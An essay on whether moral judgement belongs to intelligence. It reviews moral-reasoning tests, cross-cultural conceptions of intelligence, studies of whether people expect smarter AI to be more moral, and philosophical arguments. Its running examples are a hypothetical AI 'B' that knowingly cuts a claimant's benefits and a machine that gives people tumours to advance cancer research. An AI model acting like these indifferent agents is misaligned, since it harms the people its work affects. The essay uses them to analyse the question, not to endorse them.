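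Narvaez has the more demanding idea that moral maturity is a kind of expertise, which people acquire through practice and feedback, as chess players and nurses acquire theirs. Fair and Fasko list fairly specific skills for moral sensitivity, including taking other people's perspectives, preventing social bias and identifying the consequences of different options. Such expertise should show in people's performance, and to some extent it does. In one experiment, students read moral arguments and then recalled them. Those with higher moral-judgement scores remembered more of the most sophisticated arguments, even when the researchers controlled for age and education. But a popular measure of moral sensitivity, developed in Finland from Narvaez's list of skills, is again a self-rating questionnaire.

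Robert Sternberg connects ethics to wisdom. His theory of successful intelligence has analytical, creative and practical parts and, as Schneider and colleagues describe it, concerns success at goals that people set for themselves in their own culture. In his view, wisdom means using those abilities for a common good. A wise person balances their own interests with those of other people and of larger bodies such as a community, over both the short and the long term, and decides whether to adapt to their surroundings, change them or leave. Sternberg treats wisdom as distinct from intelligence and thinks a person can have a good deal of one without the other. Very intelligent people can therefore be foolish, for example by believing that they are too clever to be caught.

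Sternberg also divides ethical behaviour into eight steps. A person notices an event that calls for a response, sees that it has an ethical side, decides that this side is important enough to act on, and takes personal responsibility for acting. They then work out which ethical rule applies, decide how it applies to the case, prepare for the repercussions, and act. In the benefits office, A fails at the first or second step. B could work out the rule and how to apply it, but it never takes responsibility for acting. Psychologists could write performance tests for several of these steps. However, taking responsibility and acting depend partly on motivation, and a test of wisdom needs judges who agree on what the common good is.

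### The Defining Issues Test

The most widely used test of moral judgement is the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which does not rely on self-ratings. James Rest developed it as a multiple-choice alternative to Lawrence Kohlberg's long interviews. *Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* summarises the three levels of Kohlberg's theory. At the lowest level, people think about punishment and personal benefit, and at the next, about social norms and good relationships. At the highest, "postconventional" level, they judge laws and norms themselves by universal moral principles.

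In a well-known dilemma from the original version, a man considers stealing a drug that he cannot afford to save his dying wife. The person taking the test reads a list of considerations, such as whether a community's laws should be upheld, and rates and ranks them by importance. The current version has five dilemmas with 12 considerations each, according to *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education*. The traditional score gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to the four considerations that the person ranks highest. It is the percentage of points that go to postconventional considerations, regardless of whether the person would, for example, steal the drug. Someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third in every dilemma gets 6 points out of 10 each time, and so scores 60%.

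The DIT therefore has better and worse answers only if Kohlberg was right about which considerations are more advanced. In 1983 the psychologist Nicholas Emler and two colleagues argued that the test mostly measures political attitudes. They asked conservative and moderate students to answer as a left-wing radical would, and the students' scores went up. This is a problem for a test of ability, since people can't usually raise their score on a vocabulary test by answering as someone else would. Rest and his colleagues deny that DIT scores can be reduced to politics, and *To kill or not to kill*, a systematic review of tests of moral decision-making, considers the DIT a possible gold standard because of its reliability and validity. The same review warns that the DIT is poorly suited to distinguishing between morally mature people who hold different views.

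### Is it just verbal ability?

Kohlberg estimated that moral reasoning correlates with intelligence at between 0.30 and 0.50, and Rest gave a similar figure. The two measures therefore share between 9% and 25% of their variation (the correlation squared). Kohlberg had predicted roughly this moderate overlap, and moral reasoning could still be partly distinct from intelligence.

*Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?* (Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow, 1995) reports two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the Defining Issues Test, a test of moral reasoning, than average-ability peers and first-year college students four or five years older. Their verbal ability appeared to account for the advantage, and Sanders and colleagues found no evidence that the test measures anything else.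 They advised anyone studying moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too.

Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, say that the DIT picks up the beginnings of moral understanding, which are largely intuitive and non-verbal, while Kohlberg's interview requires people to put their reasoning into words. The DIT does ask people to recognise a good reason rather than compose one, but they still have to read and compare 60 short statements, some of them abstract, so a large vocabulary probably helps.

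Some results are hard to explain by verbal ability alone. Researchers tested 61 adolescents and young adults in 1977 and again in 1979. After controlling for verbal ability, they found that DIT scores rose between the two tests and differed between educational groups. *Regression of Moral Reasoning during Medical Education* describes a decline during students' clinical years, and their vocabulary seems unlikely to shrink at the same time. It also reports that education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in DIT scores, more than is usually estimated for intelligence. But education also improves vocabulary, so this figure doesn't separate moral reasoning from verbal ability.

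Studies of gifted children add only limited evidence. In *Moral Judgment Developmental Differences between Gifted Youth and College Students*, Derryberry, Wilson and Snyder (2005) found that 97 gifted young people scored higher than 140 college students on moral judgement and on the ACT, an American college admissions test. Fair and Fasko object that studies of this type often treat "gifted" as if it meant "intelligent", although schools choose gifted pupils in many ways, including teachers' nominations. In one Spanish study of 44 children, an unspecified professional judged which ones had high ability.

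With younger children the correlation may disappear. Beißert and Hasselhorn, in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, gave 129 German children aged six to eight an intelligence test made up of figures and told them four picture stories, in which a child steals sweets, hides someone's property, picks on someone or refuses to share. The children said how the wrongdoer would feel and why. Neither the emotions they described nor their reasons correlated with intelligence. One possible explanation is that the intelligence test required little language, so verbal ability could not link it to the moral measure as it might with the DIT. Another is that the questions came closer to moral motivation than to judgement, and CHC theory gives no reason to expect that a child who is good at completing patterns will feel guiltier about stealing.

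### What the scores predict

*Validity study using factor analyses on the Defining Issues Test-2* reports that postconventional judgement is associated with moral motivation and behaviour. The link seems fairly loose. *About the DIT*, from the test's own research centre, the Center for the Study of Ethical Development, describes an additional "utilizer" score, which measures how well the considerations a person ranks highest match the action they choose. This score is meant to improve predictions of behaviour, which would hardly be needed if the main score predicted behaviour well.

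To show that moral judgement matters separately, researchers would also need to rule out intelligence, which predicts some moral behaviour by itself, as it did with the soldiers' dice. The correlation between a moral test and behaviour after removing the effect of verbal ability is

(r_MB − r_MV × r_VB) / √((1 − r_MV²)(1 − r_VB²))

where M is the moral test, B is behaviour and V is verbal ability. Suppose the moral test correlates with good behaviour at 0.25 and with verbal ability at 0.5, and verbal ability correlates with good behaviour at 0.4. The result is (0.25 − 0.20) / √(0.75 × 0.84), or about 0.06. A respectable correlation has almost disappeared. If verbal ability correlated with behaviour at only 0.1, the result would be about 0.23, and nearly all of the original correlation would survive. The published link between DIT scores and behaviour therefore can't tell us how much moral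 judgement adds unless the same study measured verbal ability.

### The route that emotional intelligence took

Emotional intelligence once had similar problems. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed a social intelligence alongside the abstract and mechanical kinds, but the first major test of it proved hard to distinguish from a test of verbal ability. Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed the narrower idea of emotional intelligence in 1990 and, with David Caruso, later produced a test with scored answers, the MSCEIT. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) gave 688 students fifteen tests of five established abilities and six tests of how well people perceive, understand and manage emotions. The emotional tests formed their own cluster beneath general intelligence, and MacCann and colleagues suggested adding emotional intelligence to CHC theory as a broad ability. *A Conceptual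 Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) found supporting evidence using different tests on 830 people.

The MSCEIT's developers now treat the matter as settled. In 2016, Schneider, Mayer (one of those developers) and Newman were more cautious and warned against revising the list every time a new study appears.

*Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* reports that emotional intelligence correlates with verbal intelligence at about 0.35, which is within Kohlberg's range for moral reasoning. Overlap with verbal ability is therefore not enough to disqualify moral judgement as an intelligence. Moral judgement mainly lacks a study like MacCann's that uses several different moral tests and a full set of cognitive tests, since the DIT alone can't form a cluster. Even then, a cluster might not appear, because the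 study of 385 dental students found that Rest's four components were largely independent.

| Condition for a broad ability | Emotional intelligence | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Clear range of problems | Perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions | Psychologists disagree about what counts as moral |
| Performance tests | Yes | The DIT, if one accepts Kohlberg's levels |
| Grows with age and correlates with other abilities | Yes | Yes for the DIT; no correlation with intelligence in Beißert and Hasselhorn's young children |
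| Distinguishable from other abilities | Yes, in two large studies | Sanders and colleagues could not separate it from verbal ability |
| Adds to predictions | Yes, usually modestly | Uncertain |
| Evolved brain systems | Preliminary evidence | A network that also does other jobs |

Scoring would be the hardest part of a moral intelligence test. The original MSCEIT scored each answer by the share of experts who chose it, so an answer chosen by 81% earned 0.81. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) describes a stricter method for the new edition. Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the research on emotions, scored each answer to 159 questions and discussed their disagreements. They removed six questions that had no clear answer.

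Neither method transfers easily to morality. If answers were scored by how many people agreed with them, an abolitionist in a society that accepted slavery would get one of the lowest scores. A panel could consult research on moral psychology, but this would tell them what people believe to be wrong, which may differ from what is wrong. The panel could drop every question its members disagreed on, but many of the remaining questions might be like the one about burning children for fun, which reveals little about differences in ability because almost everyone answers it correctly.

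There may be enough difficult moral questions with agreed answers to make a test possible. Fair and Fasko suggest basing one on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert. He thought that rational people agree on basic moral rules, such as not killing or deceiving, and on much of what justifies breaking them, though they disagree about some cases, such as helping a terminally ill patient to die. Even children can handle exceptions to moral rules. In a study the review cites, every child aged seven or eight thought it wrong to deceive a teacher who had told a pupil not to harm others, but 82% approved of deceiving a teacher who had ordered one pupil to harm another.

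Moral sensitivity might be easier still to score. Muriel Bebeau, who worked with Rest, developed a test in which dental students listen to recorded conversations with patients and respond as the dentist. Assessors then score how well the students recognise the ethical issues. Assessors can often agree that someone has overlooked a patient's interests even if they disagree about what the dentist should do next. If several tests like this correlated more closely with one another than with vocabulary tests, and predicted something that vocabulary tests did not, moral competence would have about as good a claim to a place in CHC theory as emotional intelligence.

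## Do ordinary people count moral sense as part of intelligence and of being human?

When psychologists decide what an intelligence test should look for, they start partly from the everyday idea of intelligence that they share with other people. Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, calls such ideas implicit theories. The simplest way to study them is to ask people what an intelligent person is like. Many people mention honesty, respect or concern for others, but when they can also say what makes a person wise, they attribute many of these moral traits to wisdom instead.

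### The ideally intelligent person

Robert Sternberg and three colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in 1981. According to *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), an early account of the research, they asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence or the lack of it. *An Investigation of the Content and Context of Social Intelligence* (Mauthe, 1989) reports that 186 people made lists, after which 122 laypeople and 140 experts on intelligence rated 98 of the behaviours on a nine-point scale for how characteristic they were of an ideally intelligent person. In the laypeople's ratings, the behaviours formed three groups: practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence. The experts' ratings were similar.

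Mauthe lists twelve behaviours under social competence, and about five of them are at least partly moral. The ideally intelligent person has a social conscience, is sensitive to other people's needs and desires, is frank and honest, admits mistakes and accepts others for what they are. Other behaviours on the list, such as being curious and arriving on time for appointments, are not moral. Most of the moral items describe what someone tends to do rather than what they can do. For example, Agent B could work out what the claimant needs, but nobody would say it has a social conscience. These laypeople therefore include some moral motivation in their idea of intelligence, although psychologists such as Schneider and colleagues exclude motivation by definition. When the question was about "everyday" intelligence, the laypeople's ratings, but not the experts', also produced a separate factor that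 the researchers called character.

Teachers gave similar answers in a 1984 study by Fry, which Mauthe also describes. They described an intelligent pupil as fair, helpful and unafraid to speak the truth, but also as prompt, very popular and "anxious to please". Some of these qualities probably reflect how easy a child is to teach more than how intelligent the child is. Social traits accounted for 16% of the variation in the teachers' overall ratings, compared with 38% for cognitive traits and 7% for verbal ones.

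People asked to imagine an *ideal* person may add qualities they admire for other reasons. The 1985 research helps check for this because each participant rated the same behaviours for an ideally intelligent, an ideally creative and an ideally wise person. Sternberg then took the 40 behaviours that laypeople considered most characteristic of each ideal and had 40 Yale students sort them into piles. The behaviours for wisdom include being fair, displaying concern for others and offering solutions "on the side of right and truth". None of the behaviours he reports for intelligence is about kindness, honesty or fairness. The closest is listening to all sides of an issue, which also appears under wisdom.

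The two ideals still have a lot in common. Across 156 behaviours, laypeople's ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at 0.75. Among philosophy professors, who rated a different list, the correlation was only 0.42.

Sternberg also asked 30 adults to rate themselves and calculated how closely each one matched the two ideals. People who resembled the ideally intelligent person tended to do better on a non-verbal intelligence test (a correlation of 0.48). Resemblance to the ideally wise person had a correlation close to zero with the same test, but a clearly positive one with two tests of social intelligence. The study was small and relied on self-ratings, but the result fits the view that wisdom and intelligence are different.

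### Respect, responsibility and benevolence

All these raters were North American. *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998) reviews studies from other parts of the world, and in several of them social and moral qualities are much more prominent. Chewa adults in Zambia emphasise social responsibility, cooperativeness and obedience, and expect an intelligent child to be respectful to adults. Kenyan parents stress responsible participation in family and social life. For the Baoulé of West Africa, intelligence involves serving one's family and community and being polite and respectful to elders. In Zimbabwe, one word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships.

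Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied one such idea of intelligence in more detail in a Kenyan village. The Luo express it mainly through four words: *rieko*, which is closest to what English speakers mean by intelligence; *paro*, which is about practical thinking; *winjo*, which is about comprehension; and *luoro*, the most clearly moral of the four, which covers respect, responsibility and consideration for others. The researchers asked children's peers, teachers and other adults to rate the children on these qualities, and compared the ratings with the children's scores on Western ability tests and their school results in English and mathematics.

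The ratings seemed to reflect two underlying competences, one cognitive and one social-emotional. Only *rieko* and the cognitive competence correlated with the test scores and school results, so a child's reputation for *luoro* did little to predict how well the child would do on a Western test. Western tests may miss part of intelligence, or it could equally be that *luoro* is a separate quality, counted as "intelligence" only because the researchers used that one English word for all four Luo terms.

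The Chinese evidence is mixed. According to Sternberg and Kaufman, a review by Yang and Sternberg found that the Confucian tradition connects intelligence with benevolence and doing what is right, while the Taoist tradition stresses humility. Yang and Sternberg also studied how people in Taiwan thought of intelligence in the 1990s and found five factors: general cognitive ability, interpersonal intelligence, intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself), intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement. Self-effacement sounds like humility, and interpersonal intelligence may include some kindness, but benevolence is not a separate factor. Another study of Chinese conceptions of intelligence found only verbal reasoning, non-verbal reasoning and rote memory.

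Not all of this is evidence about moral sense. Obedience and respect for elders are virtues in many societies, but a person can have both and still do wrong. Serving one's community and taking responsibility are closer to moral sense, but they are social expectations as much as moral judgements. A study that asks only what people value in a child can't easily separate the two.

These differences also exist within a single city. In San Jose, California, Latino parents emphasised social competence in describing intelligence, while Asian and Anglo parents, like teachers, gave more weight to cognitive skills. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the more closely a group's parents agreed with the teachers, the better its children did at school. They suggest that teachers reward children who fit their own idea of intelligence. If so, a school's idea of intelligence affects children whether or not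 it is a good one.

### Morality and humanness

People could see moral sense as part of being human but not as part of intelligence. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied how people compare different kinds of mind. Their online survey of more than 2,000 people covered 18 mental capacities and 13 characters, including a baby, adults, a chimpanzee, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Participants saw the characters in pairs and judged which had more of a particular capacity.

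The capacities formed two clusters. The first, which the researchers called experience, included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and accounted for 88% of the variation. The second, agency, included self-control, memory, planning, communication, thought and morality, and accounted for another 8%. So people grouped morality with the kinds of abilities found in definitions of AGI rather than with feelings. They gave Kismet a fair amount of agency but hardly any experience.

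The clusters show only which capacities people attribute to the same characters. Most people think adults have both morality and the ability to plan and babies have neither, so the two go together in the ratings even if nobody thinks planning requires morality. The survey's description of morality also combined telling right from wrong with trying to do the right thing, so we can't tell whether moral competence alone would have joined the agency cluster. Everyone accepts that babies are human, so people evidently don't require moral ability of every human being.

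The psychologist Nick Haslam distinguishes two kinds of traits that people see as human. Some, such as rationality, civility and moral sensibility, seem *uniquely* human because they separate people from animals, and someone who appears to lack them seems like an animal. Others, such as warmth and emotional responsiveness, seem to belong to human *nature*, and someone who appears to lack them seems like a machine. B is rational and sees the moral problem in the claimant's file, so it does fairly well on uniquely human traits. It lacks something closer to warmth, so most people would probably call it cold or robotic rather than stupid.

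*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments on what people think makes someone the person they are. In one, a man has part of his brain replaced after an accident. Depending on the version, he then loses his memories, his ability to recognise objects or his moral conscience, among other changes, and participants judge whether he is still the same person. In another, people take pills that change a single trait. Moral changes had the greatest effect on judgements of identity. Personal memories also mattered a good deal, while perception and basic cognitive abilities mattered least. These results support a claim about personal identity only, because a man who has lost his conscience may seem like a stranger to his family without seeming any less human or less intelligent.

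### Tom and OmegaAI

In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether learning that an agent is intelligent leads people to expect it to be moral. They ran four pilot studies and five main studies, mostly with British participants, and preregistered all nine (recorded their plans in advance). They report 3,895 participants in total, but the samples they list add up to 3,913.

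In the main studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Studies 1a and 1b defined intelligence broadly, as the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. They defined morality as making morally good decisions, caring about the welfare of people and other conscious creatures, avoiding harm to them and knowing to do the right thing. This definition includes moral competence and moral motivation.

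In Study 1a, participants read that experts had tested the agent and found it extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. They then rated it on scales from 1 to 7. Participants expected a highly intelligent agent to be more moral than one low in intelligence, and the description accounted for about 11% of the variation in their ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.11). They also expected a highly moral agent to be more intelligent than an immoral one (a partial eta squared of 0.15), and they thought an immoral Tom was less intelligent than an equally immoral OmegaAI.

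In Study 1b, intelligence rose suddenly from very low to superhuman, either because Tom took a pill or because a breakthrough in machine learning improved OmegaAI. The pill raised Tom's morality rating by about 0.2 points, while the breakthrough raised OmegaAI's by about 1.1. Myers and Everett find this surprising because humans depend on cooperation, which gives an intelligent person some reason to behave well. They see less reason to expect the same of a machine.

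Participants might have meant only that a more intelligent agent would know more about morality. To find out, Myers and Everett changed both definitions in Studies 2a and 2b. They told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve "whatever goal" the agent was working towards, and they divided morality into competence and motivation. They asked three questions about competence (whether the agent knew and understood moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why its actions were right or wrong) and three about motivation (whether it was concerned to avoid harm, wanted to help others, and cared about fairness).

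Even under this definition, people expected the more intelligent agent to be better motivated. In Study 2a, describing the agent as highly intelligent had a very large effect on competence ratings (0.50) and a smaller but still substantial effect on motivation ratings (0.16). In Study 2b, the sudden increase in intelligence raised competence ratings by about 2.4 points for both agents, and motivation ratings by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. In Study 3, people directly rated how much the breakthrough would change each quality, with zero meaning no change. On average, they expected both kinds of morality to increase, this time by about the same amount for Tom as for the AI.

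The results for trust and danger were less uniform. Numbers in the table are effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Study | Participants | Trust in OmegaAI | Trust in Tom | Danger from OmegaAI | Danger from Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: high or low intelligence | 695 | Higher | Higher | No effect | Lower |
| 1b: sudden increase | 739 | Higher | No increase | Not reduced | Higher |
| 2a: high or low, as goal achievement | 353 | Higher | Higher, by less | No effect | No effect |
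| 2b: sudden increase, as goal achievement | 362 | Higher (1.05) | No clear change (0.12) | Slightly lower (−0.17) | Higher (0.29) |
| 3: expected change | 365 | Higher (0.78) | Higher (0.22) | Higher (0.46) | Higher (0.20) |

Greater intelligence made people trust OmegaAI more in all five studies, but it did not reliably make them less afraid of it. Myers and Everett suggest that this is because people expect a more capable AI to be able to do more harm but also to have better intentions. Study 3 gives some support for this, and people seem to trust an agent mainly for its perceived motives. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. An expected rise in moral competence did not reduce expected danger and, after controlling for motivation, was associated with slightly less trust.

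### Why do people make the inference?

One explanation is a halo effect, the tendency to let one good quality improve our opinion of all the others. Myers and Everett argue that this can't explain everything, because it should raise all the ratings equally, but ratings of competence consistently rose more than ratings of motivation. A halo effect could still explain part of the rise in motivation ratings.

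The starting point may also matter, because participants in the "sudden increase" studies first imagined an AI with very low intelligence. Many may have pictured something like a broken calculator, with no motives. If the improved OmegaAI then seemed to have a mind, they would attribute some concern for others to it along with other mental traits. Tom has ordinary human motives before he takes the pill, which would explain why his rating rose less in Study 2b. The equal results for Tom and OmegaAI in Study 3 count against this explanation, though not decisively. A good test would be to ask how motivated each agent was to *hurt* people. If that rating rose too, people would be inferring that a clever machine has motives, but not that those motives are good.

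People may also be generalising from real systems. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable AI models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who relies on the pattern could therefore misjudge a capable model that never had the training. If the public came to believe that intelligence alone makes AI safe, companies would also face less pressure to continue the work that makes the belief roughly true. The danger ratings suggest that the British public is not that complacent yet, but participants were rating short descriptions of imaginary agents, and people may behave differently with a system they use every day.

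### What people's answers can establish

We can't infer from any of this whether intelligent machines will be moral. A widespread belief that tall candidates make better leaders could help us predict elections without showing that height improves leadership. Myers and Everett make much the same point about their own results, noting that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, could be true or false whatever the public thinks of it.

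Sternberg is more willing to take everyday opinion as a guide. He argues that people's conceptions of intelligence largely agree with psychologists' theories, so if one is wrong, so is the other. His evidence is that people who more closely resemble the ideally intelligent person tend to do better on tests. But that ideal consists largely of behaviours such as reasoning clearly and solving problems, which could account for the entire correlation. The correlation therefore doesn't separately support counting a social conscience as part of intelligence.

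People's opinions are better evidence about what "intelligence" means, and the 1981 ratings and the African studies suggest that many people think of it as partly moral. The OmegaAI studies are less relevant than they look, because people can expect one quality to accompany another without counting it as part of the other. We expect tall people to be heavy, but weight is not part of what "tall" means. People may not even endorse the connections they make. In a 2018 study by Stellar and Willer, which Myers and Everett describe, participants judged people who had behaved immorally to be less competent, but also said that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance.

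Researchers would need to ask about an agent like B, which is both brilliant and indifferent, to learn whether ordinary people think intelligence *requires* moral sense. Myers and Everett did not have participants rate such an agent. They varied one trait at a time, and they recommend varying both together in future work. If most people still called B highly intelligent, moral sense would be part of their ideal of intelligence but not a requirement for being intelligent.

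## Is a mind without moral sense less than humanly intelligent?

Surveys can't settle whether agent B, which is brilliant but indifferent, has all of human intelligence, because people who call B highly intelligent may have overlooked something that follows from their own idea of intelligence. Philosophers have tried to show that they have, with arguments based on the breadth of human thought, what it takes to decide well, or the kind of mind that produces human behaviour.

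### The argument from generality

The simplest argument needs only the usual definition of AGI and the fact that people make moral judgements.

1. A system has human-level general intelligence only if it can do the wide range of cognitive tasks that people do, about as well as they can.
2. Making moral judgements is one of those tasks.
3. Therefore, a system has human-level general intelligence only if it can make moral judgements about as well as people can.

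In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) adopts the grading in *Levels of AGI* and adds moral tasks to the range a system must cover, because they are a significant part of everyday human thinking. A "competent" AGI must then reach at least the human average in moral tasks. A well-known definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, may already include moral ability. In a talk contrasting cognitive and behavioural definitions, MINT Research gives his as human level at all cognitive functions, with "social/moral cognition" among the examples.

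The best objection is that moral judgement is not really a cognitive task. Freire and colleagues note that accounts of human moral judgement usually place inference alongside emotion, bodily experience, social learning and participation in shared practices. Emotivists such as the philosopher A. J. Ayer went further and held that "stealing is wrong" expresses a feeling and is neither true nor false. If they are right, a system that made no moral judgements would lack an attitude, like a taste for strawberries, rather than a cognitive ability.

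Lu replies that theories of this kind still allow for moral reasoning, because attitudes can fit together well or badly. Suppose a benefits officer disapproves of making people pay for other people's mistakes, sees that stopping the claimant's payments would do exactly that, and approves of stopping them anyway. The officer's thinking is faulty even if no moral statement is true. Much of moral reasoning is also plainly cognitive, such as spotting the mistyped digit and foreseeing what a month without income would do to the claimant. An emotivist can accept that some people are better at these things than others, and the argument depends only on that.

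A system might also qualify without having the skill yet. An essay in The Hinternet suggests that defenders of AGI mean a system that could in principle *learn* any intellectual task a human could. It need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Uzbekistan, if it could learn it. So agent A could count as generally intelligent while failing to notice the wrong in the claimant's file, if it could learn to notice such things. But few people ever need Karakalpak, whereas nearly every adult makes moral judgements. If A had read as many case files as an experienced official and still saw only savings, we would have reason to doubt that it could learn.

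### Why B passes

Lu requires more than moral competence for an AI to have ethics of its own. The AI needs moral reasoning, which includes working out its own principles; moral intentionality, which means intending to do what is right because of those principles; and moral reflection, which means revising the principles when they prove inconsistent. Lu defines all three by what they do in the system, so none of them requires consciousness. Lu also distinguishes intention, which is commitment to a plan, from motivation. Someone can fully intend to keep a promise while feeling hardly any desire to keep it.

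B fails Lu's test because it does not intend to do right, but the argument from generality does not seem to justify requiring that intention. If we asked B to derive moral principles, find a contradiction in them, or draw up the plan that a conscientious official would follow, it would do each task as well as anyone. It just wouldn't adopt the plan, much as a dentist can refuse to pull a tooth without losing the ability to do so. The argument rests on comparing machines with people by the tasks they can do, so it supports requiring at most moral competence.

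Lu's second reason for adding moral tasks is that moral capacity is a significant part of being a person. Some accounts of persons do include motivation. *Artificial Persons* discusses the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that persons have a "sense of justice", meaning that they can understand and apply the principles of justice and normally have an effective desire to act from them. B has no such desire. However, Rawls was describing people who could live together as citizens on fair terms, and a machine could match human thinking without being fit for citizenship.

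Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, may seem to offer a way to exclude B. He points out that in chess we can replace "a good move" with "a move that makes winning more likely", but nothing similar can replace "good" across everything a general system might do. A machine told to cure cancer might give people tumours to run more experiments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should instead learn people's preferences and try to satisfy them. Sparks objects that people can prefer terrible things, and that whole societies have preferred to keep some people subservient because of their race or sex. He concludes that a machine must be able to consider whether satisfying a preference would be right, even when it is certain what the preference is.

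For Sparks, making moral judgements involves stepping back from one's own motives and letting the answer affect what one does. By that standard B makes no moral judgements, even in its memo, and a motivational internalist would agree. But Sparks's conclusion is about *good* AGI. The machine that causes tumours is frightening because it is so capable, and the example would lose its point if the machine's indifference made it unintelligent. Qureshi and colleagues likewise write that "true AGI" must operate within an ethical framework, and their reason is to prevent harmful outcomes. These are good reasons to build machines with a moral sense, but they don't show that B is less intelligent for lacking one.

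### The argument from practical reason

One could also criticise B for reasoning brilliantly about how to cut costs but never properly considering whether doing so is worthwhile.

1. Human intelligence includes practical reason, the ability to work out what to do. This covers choosing ends as well as finding means to them.
2. An agent that reasons well about ends will adopt moral ones.
3. Therefore, an agent that has no moral ends lacks part of human intelligence, or fails to use it.

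There is a fair case that human intelligence includes working out which goals to pursue. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that people and other natural agents change their end goals as well as their plans, whereas most AI systems get their goals from outside. They connect this to flexibility, because an agent with built-in responses adapts less well when circumstances change. They also say that more sophisticated agents can regulate themselves in light of norms. Chen and his colleagues, who claim that AGI has arrived, don't think intelligence requires a system to set its own goals, but one objection in the Daily Nous discussion of their article is that it may well require this.

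The claim that good reasoning leads to moral ends is much more contentious. Aristotle defends a version of it in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the goal is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom, or phronesis, requires both cleverness and the right goal, which comes from good character. Reasoning about action starts from a view of what is best, and Aristotle thinks only a good person sees this clearly, because wickedness distorts our view. He concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

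Aristotle allows that a bad person can deliberate correctly in one sense. A clever bad man works out how to get what he wants and gets it, though what he gets is "a great evil". He therefore separates deliberating well about a particular end from deliberating well without qualification. He also separates practical wisdom, which commands action, from understanding, which only judges. B's memo looks like a product of understanding, because the judgment in it is sound but has no effect on what B does.

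B is also a problem for Aristotle. If wickedness distorts our view of what is best, B's memo should contain mistakes, but it contains none. Aristotle could answer that B is only repeating what good people have said, as a student can recite a proof without following it. That answer would be convincing if B went wrong in unfamiliar cases, but less so if B kept making sound judgements about situations nobody had written about.

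A larger difficulty is that Aristotle's argument is about wisdom, so it applies to intelligence only if intelligence includes practical wisdom. Aristotle uses a different word, "cleverness", for the ability that good and bad people can share. In his terms, we can call B clever but unwise. The American laypeople Sternberg studied made a similar distinction when they put fairness and concern for others under wisdom.

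### Kant and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant tried to base morality on rational agency, without relying on a good upbringing. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that rational agents act on principles and should act only on those they could will everyone to follow. His best-known example is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he knows he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises. The man's plan works only because other people don't follow his principle, so he cannot consistently will that they should.

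Kant, however, thought that a being could be intelligent without being moral. In a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he describes a being that reasons superbly about how to satisfy its inclinations but never suspects that a moral law exists. Two years later, in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that even a nation of devils could organise a working state if they were intelligent. He would have recognised A and B as beings of this kind. On his view, such beings lack the part of practical reason that makes someone morally responsible.

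Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is the best-known modern attempt to close this gap. She starts from the ability to step back that Sparks describes. A person who notices a desire can ask whether to act on it, and needs a reason either way. People find reasons in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being a nurse or someone's friend. We need such identities because we are reflective beings who cannot act without reasons. So anyone who values being a nurse implicitly values their own humanity, the source of that need. Korsgaard adds that reasons are by nature shareable, so anyone who values their own humanity must value everyone's.

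In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. The Mafioso reflects on his desires, has a practical identity and feels bound by it, so he sometimes feels bound to murder. Korsgaard answers that if he reflected further, he would find a deeper obligation to give up the role. Her answer works only if valuing one's own humanity requires valuing everyone's, and many philosophers think a person could do the first without the second.

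### Gewirth's steps

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made the most explicit argument of this type in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wrote it in the first person to show what any agent must accept from its own point of view.

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard my purpose as good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I can't pursue purposes in general without freedom and well-being, so I must regard my own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
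4. I must therefore claim a right to them, because otherwise I would be accepting that other people may take them away.
5. My ground for claiming this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
6. Every other agent with purposes has the same ground, so I must accept that they have the same right.
7. I must therefore respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth calls the conclusion the principle of generic consistency. In the benefits office, B acts for a purpose, which it can't pursue if someone switches it off. The claimant has purposes too, so if the argument works, B contradicts itself when it stops her payments.

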